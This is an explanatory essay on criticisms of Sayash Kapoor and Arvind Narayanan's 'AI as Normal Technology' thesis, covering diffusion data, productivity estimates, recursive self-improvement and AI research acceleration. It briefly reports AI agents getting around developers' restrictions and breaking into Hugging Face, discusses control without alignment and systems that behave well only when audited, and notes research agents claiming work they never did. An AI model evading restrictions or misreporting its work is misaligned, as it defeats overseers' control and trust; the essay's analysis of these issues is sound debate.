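# Criticisms of Sayash Kapoor's normal-technology view and the replies to them

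## The normal-technology thesis and its critics

Sayash Kapoor is a doctoral candidate in computer science at Princeton University, where Arvind Narayanan is a professor of computer science. They wrote the book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), and the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published their essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025.

In the essay, "normal" technologies include electricity and the internet, so calling AI normal does not imply that its effects will be small. Kapoor and Narayanan argue against accounts, hopeful or fearful, that treat AI as something like a separate species on its way to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive work. Their thesis is a description, a prediction and a prescription. They describe today's AI as a tool, and predict that AI will transform the economy and society over decades, with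 people and organisations still in charge. They prescribe that people keep control of AI, which they say is possible without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They offer the prediction as the median outcome, attach no probabilities to it, and say that they do not know what will follow the world they describe.

### From a model to a changed profession

The argument starts from the gap between having a capability and using it. In slides for a World Bank conference that share the essay's title, Narayanan divides the path from one to the other into four stages: methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. The law journal Jotwell has used law firms to explain a shorter version of this scheme.

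If a developer trains a better language model, one that can summarise a contract or draft a brief, that is progress in methods, but it doesn't yet change how lawyers work. A software company then builds a research tool on the model, which requires connecting it to a database of case law, keeping clients' documents confidential and catching invented citations. Once lawyers can buy the tool, the capability is deployed. In early adoption, individual lawyers try it, learn which tasks they can trust it with, and change their habits. In adaptation, whole institutions change. Law firms rethink their fees and how they train juniors, insurers settle who pays for a machine's mistake, and courts write rules for filings that lawyers prepare with AI. Early adoption and adaptation together make up diffusion, which is the spread of use along with the changes that productive use requires.

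Each stage has its own limits on speed, and a better model does little to make courts or insurers move faster. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, point to air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the harm from the delay is obvious. They add that even wide use of AI may bring society little benefit. They give legal services as one example of a field so competitive that productivity gains feed an arms race, as when each side in a lawsuit answers long filings with longer ones.

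Critics have attacked four claims that Kapoor and Narayanan build on this picture:

1. AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy and use it, and not while a laboratory is developing it.
2. Its large effects on the economy and society will take decades.
3. People can control AI systems from outside, through monitoring, auditing and restricted access, even if nobody solves alignment, the problem of training a system so that its behaviour fits human values and expectations.
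4. Policy should centre on resilience, meaning society's capacity to absorb harm and respond to it, instead of nonproliferation, meaning limits on who can build or obtain powerful AI.

A reader need not accept all four together. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their economic and safety arguments overlap little, so it is coherent to accept one without the other. The economic argument is that improved capabilities will not overcome the barriers to diffusion, and the safety argument is that control without alignment is feasible. But they added that both arguments presuppose that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on how one defines it. Someone who thinks superintelligence is possible therefore has grounds to doubt both.

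Many readers have split the thesis this way. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepted that AI's effects on jobs would be slow but thought its risks abnormal enough to justify extraordinary action by governments. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight Institute, May 2026), clarifying that slow diffusion gives no protection against misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI. Their case on misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and on how well society prepares. This is a separate argument with its own evidence, so being right about the labour market would not strengthen it.

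### The order of the exchange

The best-known rival account, the scenario *AI 2027*, coincidentally came out two weeks before the essay. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. In the scenario, companies use AI to do AI research, and better systems then build still better ones. Within a few years this process, known as recursive self-improvement, produces a superintelligence that humans may be unable to contain. People well outside the field read the scenario, including Vice President JD Vance, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Commentators soon paired *AI 2027* and the essay as the fast and slow forecasts.

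Alexander, a physician and essayist, replied in the summer of 2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written for the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*. He disputed the claims that diffusion must be slow, that AI progress has strict speed limits, that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible, and that control is enough without alignment. He also objected to setting aside risks because they are speculative or distant. His group disagreed most deeply about self-improvement, expecting AI to enter a self-improving loop within two to ten years and become so capable that any list of things AI cannot do would be irrelevant. Kapoor and Narayanan had given that possibility little consideration.

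Narayanan and Kapoor declined to rebut Alexander point by point. In their September 2025 guide, they wrote that he had mostly talked past them because the cruxes he identified were not theirs. They said they had seen little reason to discuss self-improvement because it could not remove bottlenecks outside the AI system. They preferred moderated conversations to an exchange of rebuttals, and had held eight to ten by then.

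These contacts led to a joint statement in November 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft, and Kapoor, Narayanan, Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland revised it until it represented their views. They all accepted that AI will be a normal technology until the arrival of strong AGI, which they defined as AI able to learn, adapt, act alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and that strong AGI developed and deployed within the next decade would not be normal. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that developers should be more transparent with the public. The two camps still disagreed about how near strong AGI is and whether outside controls would work against it.

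Criticism picked up again in 2026. Besides Thompson's essay, *AI is not normal technology*, posted on the discussion forum LessWrong, covered many of Alexander's points with another year of evidence. In July, the AI Futures Project proposed slowing research to keep superintelligence from arriving before 2040, Axios reported. In September, after a series of incidents in which AI agents got around their developers' restrictions, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) published *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. At over 13,000 words, it was their most substantial writing on safety since the original essay.

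### Is there anything to refute?

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, wrote in 2026 that any version of the thesis that is still viable is either a truism or stretches the meaning of "normal". He was writing after OpenAI agents had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

Kapoor and Narayanan themselves provided much of the basis for this charge. In the guide, they restated the thesis by describing a long causal chain between AI capabilities and their effects on society, with many points where people can intervene. They wrote that anyone who shares that causal understanding already subscribes to the thesis. They granted that this makes the thesis "almost tautological in many readers' minds" and called it "a very weak claim".

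Kapoor and Narayanan call AI "normal" because they want people to treat it as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies. They do not mean that it is mundane or predictable, and they are not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal kinds. Its social effects may still be surprising. Most observers did not foresee AI companions or the delusions that flattering chatbots can feed, while the election manipulation that many had predicted did not materialise. Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been the better title, but they kept "normal" to signal their opposition to the idea that AI is an exception among technologies.

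The clarification answers some early readers. Ethan Zuckerman, reviewing the debate for Prospect in June 2025, sympathised with the argument but worried that "normal" suggested AI would behave as understandably as older technologies. The guide rejects that implication. Ben Recht, quoted in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, thought computing was too complex and weird to be called either "snake oil" or "normal". Audrey Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, objects from the opposite side, arguing that the word concedes too much to the industry by making AI one more step in a story of inevitable progress. But the more meanings Kapoor and Narayanan give up, the less the word rules out. A reader commenting in German on their newsletter put the difficulty well, asking what could refute the thesis if slow and fast diffusion, and small and large harms, can all count as normal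 technology.

Their defence is that two worldviews can contradict each other even though each looks tautological to the people who hold it. This is right as far as it goes, since a statement that informed opponents deny is hardly a truism. But nobody at the AI Futures Project disputes that several steps lie between a trained model and a changed economy. They dispute a further claim in the guide's restatement, that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so no amount of self-improvement can overcome them. That is a substantial claim about the world, and quite possibly a false one. The label "very weak" fits only the causal chain. Nearly everyone accepts that chain, but accepting it doesn't commit them to any view about how long it is or how easily people can control its results.

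The claim about deployment is the closest of the four to Casper's truism, and whether it can be refuted depends on what counts as deployment. If a developer's own use of its model counts, harm can hardly come before deployment, so the claim cannot be refuted. If deployment means putting a capability into a product for users, the claim can fail, because agents that serve no customer can cause harm, as at Hugging Face. Alexander's reply relies on the same distinction. The most important adopters in *AI 2027* include the AI laboratories themselves, which face little regulation and don't need to be persuaded to use their own models. Kapoor and Narayanan later conceded part of this when they agreed in the joint statement that rapid gains in capability would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic if they occurred in secret. Such gains would pose a risk during development, even if a laboratory's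 internal use is called deployment.

The claim about decades can plainly turn out false, though for some months it was unclear by what date. Alexander complained that he could not get Kapoor and Narayanan to commit to one, and guessed from their comparison with industrialisation and electricity that they meant 50 to 100 years. Asked about 2027, they replied that it would look "pretty much like the world in 2025". They refused to describe 2035 or 2045 because, they said, such scenarios make sense only within the other worldview. They also wrote that human choices could bring about radically different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*, which would have left them an excuse whatever happened. They removed most of that excuse in the joint statement, where they named strong AGI within a decade as a condition under which their view would have failed, and predicted that for at least the next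 50 years there will be many jobs in which humans outperform the best AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that control without alignment is possible and that "it doesn't even seem particularly hard". Repeated failures of competent monitoring, or a system that learned to behave well only when audited, would count against this claim. Alexander agrees that control is valuable while AI stays close to human ability, but denies that it would hold against something much more capable. This disagreement stems partly from the one about superintelligence, because Kapoor and Narayanan think the hardest case never arises.

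The recommendation to pursue resilience rests on premises specific enough to check. Kapoor and Narayanan base their reply to Thompson on the observation that adversaries can match the most advanced models within months. Restrictions would therefore delay adversaries by only months, and a government determined to delay them longer would have to control open models, product releases and eventually research. The advice would be wrong if restrictions could hold for years without an intolerable burden, or if a single attack could do damage from which no society recovers. Even if the advice is sound, it could fail in practice, because resilience requires legislatures, agencies, hospitals and utilities to act together. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the United States federal government is not known for competence at that kind of work.

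## Does AI spread slowly through the economy?

Kapoor and Narayanan's economic argument begins with uses in which mistakes can do serious harm, such as medicine, insurance and criminal justice. Institutions need evidence that an AI system is safe before they let it make such decisions. This evidence is hard to get for complex models because nobody can foresee every situation in which they will run, and regulators add their own requirements. Organisations must also change before they benefit from a new tool. In his World Bank slides, Narayanan cites the electrification of factories as a precedent. Owners who only swapped a steam engine for an electric motor gained little, and they gained much more when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors. Kapoor and Narayanan hold that better models do little to shorten either process, and that economic effects therefore lag capabilities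 by decades.

Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that slow adoption holds back the technology itself, because AI increasingly has to learn from practice instead of from the internet. In their example of self-driving cars, better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which gave developers the data to improve the software again. Safety limited how far each round could expand, and the process took over two decades. Alexander replied that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay mostly reflects how inefficiently today's AI learns from data, which could improve. His reply is a good reason not to treat two decades as a fixed limit, but more efficient learning wouldn't shorten the time that regulators and insurers need before they trust a car that already drives well.

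### The evidence in the original essay

Kapoor and Narayanan relied on an earlier paper, *Against Predictive Optimization*, for the claim about safety. It covers about 50 systems that predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or whether a child is at risk of maltreatment. Most used regression, a decades-old statistical technique, on a small set of hand-picked variables. None used transformers, the architecture behind modern language models.

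They also described a tool that the medical records company Epic sold for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. This is a good reason for hospitals to be careful, but weaker evidence that they are, since they had installed the tool before anyone discovered how badly it worked.

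Their figures on general use came from Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, the first nationally representative American survey on the subject. In August 2024, 39.4% of adults under 65 used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. To estimate the effect on productivity, Bick and colleagues multiplied the share of hours by the gain in each assisted hour:

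gain in labour productivity = share of hours assisted × gain per assisted hour

They assumed a gain of 25% per assisted hour, the median of five randomised studies, and warned that small studies may not generalise. At the low end, 0.5% × 25% gives 0.125%, and at the high end, 3.5% × 25% gives 0.875%. The whole range therefore comes from uncertainty about hours, with the 25% held fixed. (A worker who produces 25% more per hour needs 20% less time for the same work, so the assumption is not a 25% saving of time.)

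A later survey estimate by the same researchers was higher, at 33% per hour of use, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Workers See AI-Induced Productivity Growth, Fed Survey Shows* (2025). The share of hours has also grown, reaching 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026, as The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports. The same formula gives these results for larger shares:

| Share of work hours assisted | Productivity gain at 25% per assisted hour | Productivity gain at 33% per assisted hour |
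|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (low estimate, August 2024) | 0.125% | 0.17% |
| 3.5% (high estimate, August 2024) | 0.875% | 1.2% |
| 6.3% (second quarter of 2026) | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 25% | 6.3% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

These are one-time gains in the level of productivity, so their effect on growth depends on how quickly they arrive. A gain of 12.5% adds about 0.6 percentage points a year if it arrives over twenty years, and about 2.4 points if it arrives over five. The lower rows are probably too generous, because people tend to use AI first where it helps most. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* found that 10 extra percentage points of work time spent with AI were associated with only 1.7 extra points of time saved. The formula also assumes that a person does the work with AI's help, so it leaves out the agents that Kapoor and Narayanan's critics mostly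 have in mind, which finish whole projects alone.

### Cautious and bold adopters

Alexander believed that Kapoor and Narayanan had studied the most cautious adopters, when the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that wants a sepsis tool needs meetings, a contract, technicians and training sessions, whereas a doctor can paste a treatment plan into a chatbot and ask whether anything is missing. Alexander cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, a figure he thought about right for his own medical colleagues. He also cited a rise in AI adoption among legal professionals from 19% to 79% in a year, and a survey by the programming site Stack Overflow in which 62% of programmers already used AI to write code. He argued that chatbots spread this way because people can consult one much as they would an assistant.

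He is right that people use AI without waiting for their institutions to adopt it. Bick and colleagues noticed that a far larger share of workers than of firms reported using AI, and inferred that workers were using it at firms that had not officially adopted it. The gap was still there a year later. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, while about 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in November.

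Narayanan and Kapoor replied in September 2025 that deployment differs from diffusion. A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new capability overnight, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long, and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on a given day. They also cited an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, though often for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% in 2023.

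The figure for thinking models is weaker evidence than it looks. Narayanan and Kapoor note in the same article that use of these models rose dramatically with GPT-5, which switches between models automatically. If one product change could do that, much of the low use came from a clumsy menu rather than slow-changing habits. The medical figures are more persuasive, but they don't refute Alexander's 76%, since a doctor can consult a chatbot about treatment without asking it for a diagnosis. Neither figure shows how often the chatbot changed what happened to a patient.

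The guide does not address Alexander's separate point that the scenario in *AI 2027* depends mainly on adoption by AI laboratories, the government and the military, not on most doctors or firms adopting AI quickly. He cited a survey in which 51% of public employees used AI daily or several times a week. He also argued that hours of use are a poor measure of influence, because a White House aide could get a tariff formula from a chatbot in one session. He suspected that this had happened in April 2025, which the government denied. His objection stands on this point, because statistics on ordinary workers cannot settle whether a few powerful users will adopt AI quickly.

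This criticism has most force for the military, because Kapoor and Narayanan leave military AI out of their argument, granting that it has "unique dynamics that require a deeper analysis". *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (Sullivan, 2026) attempts such an analysis. Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy, accepts that AI may be normal in business but argues that armies lack most of the constraints that slow adoption in companies. Rivalry rewards early use, taxpayers and civilians suffer the consequences of mistakes, and secrecy keeps outsiders from finding those mistakes. The Pentagon's AI strategy tells the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", and exercises that make too little use of AI can lose resources.

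Kapoor and Narayanan could reply that handing out software isn't diffusion in an army either, and that many of the millions of military personnel with access to frontier models may use them for little. But Sullivan also describes deeper use by the Israeli military, which went from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day with AI targeting tools. The tools' accuracy is unknown, and the military adopted them without public proof that they worked, so the safety premise fails here.

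### More users, few hours

By the end of 2026, both sides had data to support their view. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users in October 2025 and, according to OpenAI, 1.2 billion in September 2026. But in the United States, the share of work hours assisted by generative AI rose only from 4.1% in late 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026.

The time saved per hour of AI use barely changed between the end of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, even though models improved greatly. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* is a data series by Bick and colleagues based on workers' estimates of how much longer their work would have taken without AI. The estimated savings rose from 1.4% to 2.2% of all work hours, but dividing each figure by the share of hours assisted gives a gain of roughly a third per assisted hour in both periods. Nearly all the extra savings came from people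 using AI for more of their time. Self-reported savings are rough, and new users may have brought easier or less suitable tasks, but this is what one would expect if Kapoor and Narayanan are right that better capabilities don't remove the barriers by themselves.

Whether the trend implies decades depends on how one extends it. If the share of work hours assisted by AI keeps growing by the same number of percentage points each year, it will reach half in about thirty years. If it keeps growing by the same percentage each year, it will reach half in about seven. Less than two years of data is too little to show which pattern the growth is following.

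More detailed surveys suggest that AI is used in most occupations but is common for few tasks. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports a survey of nearly 14,000 workers about which of their tasks AI regularly helped with. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI, but fewer than 3% of tasks were done with AI by at least half of the workers who performed them. Medical secretaries' work looks well suited to AI, and an earlier measure predicted that 61% of them would use it, but only 16.8% did. The researchers point to privacy rules and the consequences of errors in work of this kind, which supports the safety premise. They also found that people who had used AI for at least six months applied it to more tasks, so adoption may deepen as users gain experience.

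### Capability, reliability and the work around them

Lack of capability is now a much weaker explanation for slow AI adoption. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects that people had been paid to do and measures how often the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent initially met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

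The jump in Remote Labor Index scores weakens one of the essay's supporting arguments. According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, the essay holds that benchmarks mislead because the tasks that are easiest to measure least resemble professional work. The Remote Labor Index is much closer to professional work than a bar exam is, and scores on it rose about sixteenfold in roughly a year. The essay's central claim about diffusion still stands, and gains some support, because hours of use did not rise at anything like that rate.

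One reason may be the gap between capability (what a system can do when it succeeds) and reliability (how consistently it succeeds). If a system drafts nine out of ten contracts correctly, a lawyer still has to check all ten. Narayanan's slides list this gap among the limits on turning models into products, and his and Kapoor's group at Princeton found in 2026 that agents' reliability had risen far less than their capability. Likewise, a client who hired the agent that scored 41.3% would still have to find out which projects had failed.

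Software development is the best place to see the effects of fast adoption, because programmers took up AI early and face few regulations. In June 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter published *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, which divides the work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering software the team can take responsibility for. AI has sped up the writing, but people still do most of the rest. Among 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases. US software employment was still growing, though Federal Reserve economists estimated that its annual growth was about 3 percentage points lower than it would have been without AI.

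This is strong evidence against the idea that programmers will lose their jobs once AI writes the code. The "won't" in the title is harder to support. It depends partly on the expectation that people will move on to more valuable decisions whenever AI learns to make one kind, and partly on the hope that society will choose to keep humans accountable. A company under pressure from competitors might choose otherwise, and an AI system that understood customers and reliably tested its own work would be able to do the parts of the job that have not yet been automated.

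The newsletter also reports that New York State's mass-layoff notices covered about 25,000 workers over the relevant period, and that employers attributed only 46 of those job losses to AI. But employers mostly adjust by hiring fewer people, as the newsletter itself points out, so a lack of layoffs shows little. The economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen looked instead at employment, and reported in August 2026 that it was 19% lower among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI than among their peers. Their title begins "No Widespread Displacement", and the overall pattern fits gradual change. For people starting out in those occupations, though, AI may have had a substantial effect within four years of ChatGPT's release.

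### Where economists' findings point

Economists' findings support the claim of slow overall effects better than the claim of slow adoption. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) projects that AI's contribution to annual productivity growth will peak at 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035. In *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed executives at American firms and found that measured productivity gains lagged behind those the executives perceived, and that the executives expected larger gains to come.

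Generative AI's adoption speed is closer to that of earlier technologies than either side suggests. About 40% of American adults used generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release, while personal computers reached 20% after three years. Kapoor and Narayanan objected to this comparison because computers were expensive and many people use AI only occasionally. Bick and colleagues found similar adoption rates for the two technologies at work, where the employer usually pays.

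The economist Paul Krugman considers electrification a good guide to how long a technology can take to bring economic benefits, but he thinks other episodes deserve equal weight, including the productivity boom from information technology, which faded disappointingly early. If AI followed that course, it might transform the economy less than Kapoor and Narayanan expect, even after decades.

### Alexander's diffusion gap

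In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in 2026, Alexander estimated the diffusion gap, which he defined as the time between the arrival of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and the point at which AI does half of them. He gave a 25% chance that the gap will be under three years and a 50% chance that it will be under ten. He started from the personal computer, which he thought took about 20 years to spread through most jobs, and shortened the estimate because AI has so far spread faster. Regulation could lengthen the gap, and AI could shorten it by handling its own adoption, such as by connecting itself to a company's systems and training the staff.

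A median of ten years is far from overnight change, and Alexander agrees that diffusion is very hard. He differs from Kapoor and Narayanan mainly in what he expects to happen during those years. His median estimate is four years for the gap between AI that could do most knowledge work and AI that is clearly smarter than the top human geniuses in most fields. He therefore thinks superhuman AI will probably arrive while offices are still learning to use earlier systems. Surveys of current adoption can't rule this out, because the gap as he defines it hasn't started yet.

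## Would self-improving AI break the thesis?

Alexander's central objection is that AI may not remain the kind of technology whose adoption economists now measure. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) could make AI so capable that today's obstacles no longer matter. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes the end point as a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. The company says it has not reached that point and may never do so, but that such a system could arrive sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

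### Data, experiments and bottlenecks

In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that AI will probably need experiments on people and organisations, such as drug trials and tests of economic policy, to go beyond existing human knowledge, and that societies rightly limit how fast those experiments can grow. Writing for the AI Futures Project, Alexander replied, as he had about self-driving cars, that AI could learn more from less data. He expects self-improving AI to get better at this along with everything else, and sees no reason for the improvement to stop at the human level. ChatGPT already has a few hundred million conversations a day, and he asks how efficiently it would have to learn to extract social science from them.

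More efficient learning would help, but it can't replace every experiment. An AI can learn what people say from conversations, but much less about what they would do if a government changed their taxes. A trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, no matter how clever its designers are. But most drug candidates fail in trials, so an AI that chose better candidates would speed up medicine even if each trial took just as long.

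Alexander's other argument is that continuous growth can still be dangerously fast. He compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is also continuous, "but you still wouldn't want to ski down it". Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted that automated AI research would increase gradually, with no single moment at which self-improvement arrives. Alexander agrees that there will be no such moment, because exponential growth is continuous too.

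How steep the curve gets depends on the work that AI can't speed up. Suppose AI takes over a share f of the time that research requires and does that part s times faster, while the rest takes as long as before. Then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

| Share of research time AI takes over | Overall speed-up if AI does that part 100 times faster |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times |
| 90% | 9.2 times |
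| 99% | 50 times |
| 100% | 100 times |

In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, both camps agree that automating part of AI research would speed it up, but not dramatically, because something else would become the bottleneck. For the same reason, *AI 2027* predicts that the sharp acceleration will come when AI automates all of it.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better technical design cannot remove bottlenecks outside the system, which is persuasive about deploying AI. In medicine, Narayanan's favourite example, clinical trials can require thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years, which is a good reason to doubt that self-improving AI would quickly cure cancer. The reply is less persuasive about building AI. Most experiments in AI research run on computers, so a laboratory needs chips, electricity and time, but not patients or a regulator's approval.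 Those needs are external too, but a better algorithm can get more out of the same chips. The reply is therefore much weaker against the idea that self-improving AI would quickly produce a far more capable system inside a laboratory, and the critics' fears about safety depend only on that idea.

Alexander also suggests that a superintelligence could remove external obstacles itself, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. It might, but only if those obstacles had not already prevented anyone from building it.

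### How the reply changed

In April 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that their argument was "applicable even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". In September 2025, they repeated that the thesis holds even if AI improves its own capabilities, and added that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement (RSI). But in a footnote they acknowledged that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if someone achieved RSI.

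The joint statement of November 2025 went further by specifying that the thesis would fail if strong AGI were developed and deployed within a decade. Kapoor and Narayanan did not expect this because they regard strong AGI as a property of a system and its environment together. In their view, a laboratory couldn't produce it just by scaling up language models. Developing it would require a feedback loop with the real world, which would limit the pace. If strong AGI arrived slowly by that route, their framework might remain useful. The failure condition is clearer than anything in the essay, but it may be hard to apply, because they had argued in their September guide that people won't necessarily recognize AGI even after someone has built it.

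In a July keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework was correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement (RSI) as an example. But he argued that RSI would probably not have the consequences people expect. He said that RSI, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence are four different things, and that none of them implies another. The term "RSI" could itself mean anything from an automated search that keeps whichever tweaks work to a replacement for the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers worldwide. He expected near-term self-improvement to help most with qualities that a computer can check, such as speed and efficiency, and much less with creativity.

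This narrows the thesis. In September 2025, the framework covered self-improvement. By July 2026, Narayanan was treating self-improvement as a possible limit of the framework, and he needed separate arguments for optimism beyond that limit. The change is modest, since the footnote had already allowed for it. Narayanan was also speaking for himself, so it doesn't commit Kapoor.

Narayanan went further in a Substack note that September, after Anthropic published a chart of how much of its AI development it had automated. He argued that delegating tasks, automating them, automating a whole process, making faster progress and achieving recursive self-improvement (RSI) are all different, and that none of them amounts to an intelligence explosion. Even if AI did every task that people can specify, he argued, humans would still do the work between tasks, which is hard to formalise. He welcomed this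 human bottleneck because it gives people places to oversee the process. "Full RSI" could destroy that arrangement. He called such a closed loop a more important and tractable target for regulation than compute thresholds, which regulate models trained with more than a set amount of computing power.

This is sensible advice, but it fits poorly with the claim that risks arise when people deploy AI and not when they develop it. A closed research loop could run entirely inside a laboratory, and if that counts as deployment, regulators can no longer use the claim as a reason to leave development alone. It would be better to claim that the danger begins when people hand over control, which can happen before or after a product launch.

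### How fast AI research is accelerating

From August to October 2026, staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying research at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing and staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The evaluators would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI.

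If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's extra help. AI would then be speeding up progress by a factor of 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. By the formula above, AI would need to have taken over at least 40% of the research time to do this, even if it did its part instantly. This is a large effect, but people and experiments would still limit how fast research goes.

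METR's estimate is very uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, says it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that METR's report appeared shortly before Anthropic's stock market debut and describes it as commissioned by the company. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

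Critics of the thesis found the report alarming. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stressed that METR had found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. He put progress several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline and wrote that a naive extrapolation would bring full RSI in less than a year. The extrapolation is naive because it assumes that the last and least well-defined parts of research will be as easy to automate as the first. METR's finding still matters, because the thesis holds only if a strong enough external bottleneck appears at some point, and so far none has.

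METR's estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. A high score on such an index doesn't guarantee competence at real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research institute. None met the institute's standard for employees, not even the two that top its index.

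Kapoor and Narayanan helped test AI agents on longer, less defined work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was how to detect faults in a type of neural network. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, and the original authors then graded its papers.

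The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors gave the papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of their model budget unspent. When automated reviewers criticised a study's design, the agents added caveats instead of changing it. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in nearly all the same ways.

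Two projects are a small sample, and the graders had already answered the questions their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. The result also supports the thesis less than it may seem to, because poor judgment and a reluctance to start again are faults inside the system that better training might fix. They are evidence that RSI hasn't arrived, but they don't show that anything external would prevent it. Narayanan accepts this, and in his September note he set the agents' limitations aside because developers might overcome them soon.

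Tests on newer models show a similar divide between improving a solution and doing a whole research project. In *REE*, Xuan (2026) gave agents up to 12 hours to improve working solutions to 100 scientific problems. Claude Opus 5.5 beat established expert solutions on 86% of them and GPT-6.1 Sol on 81%, mostly by adapting or combining known methods. In *Into the Unknown*, Welleck (2026) asked nine agents to write papers following up on existing research, and none of the 135 papers met all the conditions scientists had set. Checks found integrity problems in 114 of them, most often claims of work the agent had never done or numbers that contradicted its records.

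### Superintelligence and the human with a machine

Kapoor and Narayanan also question whether the loop could lead to anything worth calling superintelligence. In their essay, they object that intelligence has no agreed definition and doesn't lie on a single scale. They prefer to discuss power, the ability to change one's environment, which people have always used technology to increase.

Alexander replied by citing *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines* (2017), a parody by Garfinkel and colleagues that uses the same kind of reasoning to argue that no machine could be larger than a human. Size, like intelligence, has no single definition. A snake can be longer than a person but much thinner, and a hot-air balloon is huge but floats. Yet a jumbo jet is plainly larger than a human. Alexander thinks intelligence works the same way. Nobody can say whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein,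 but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew.

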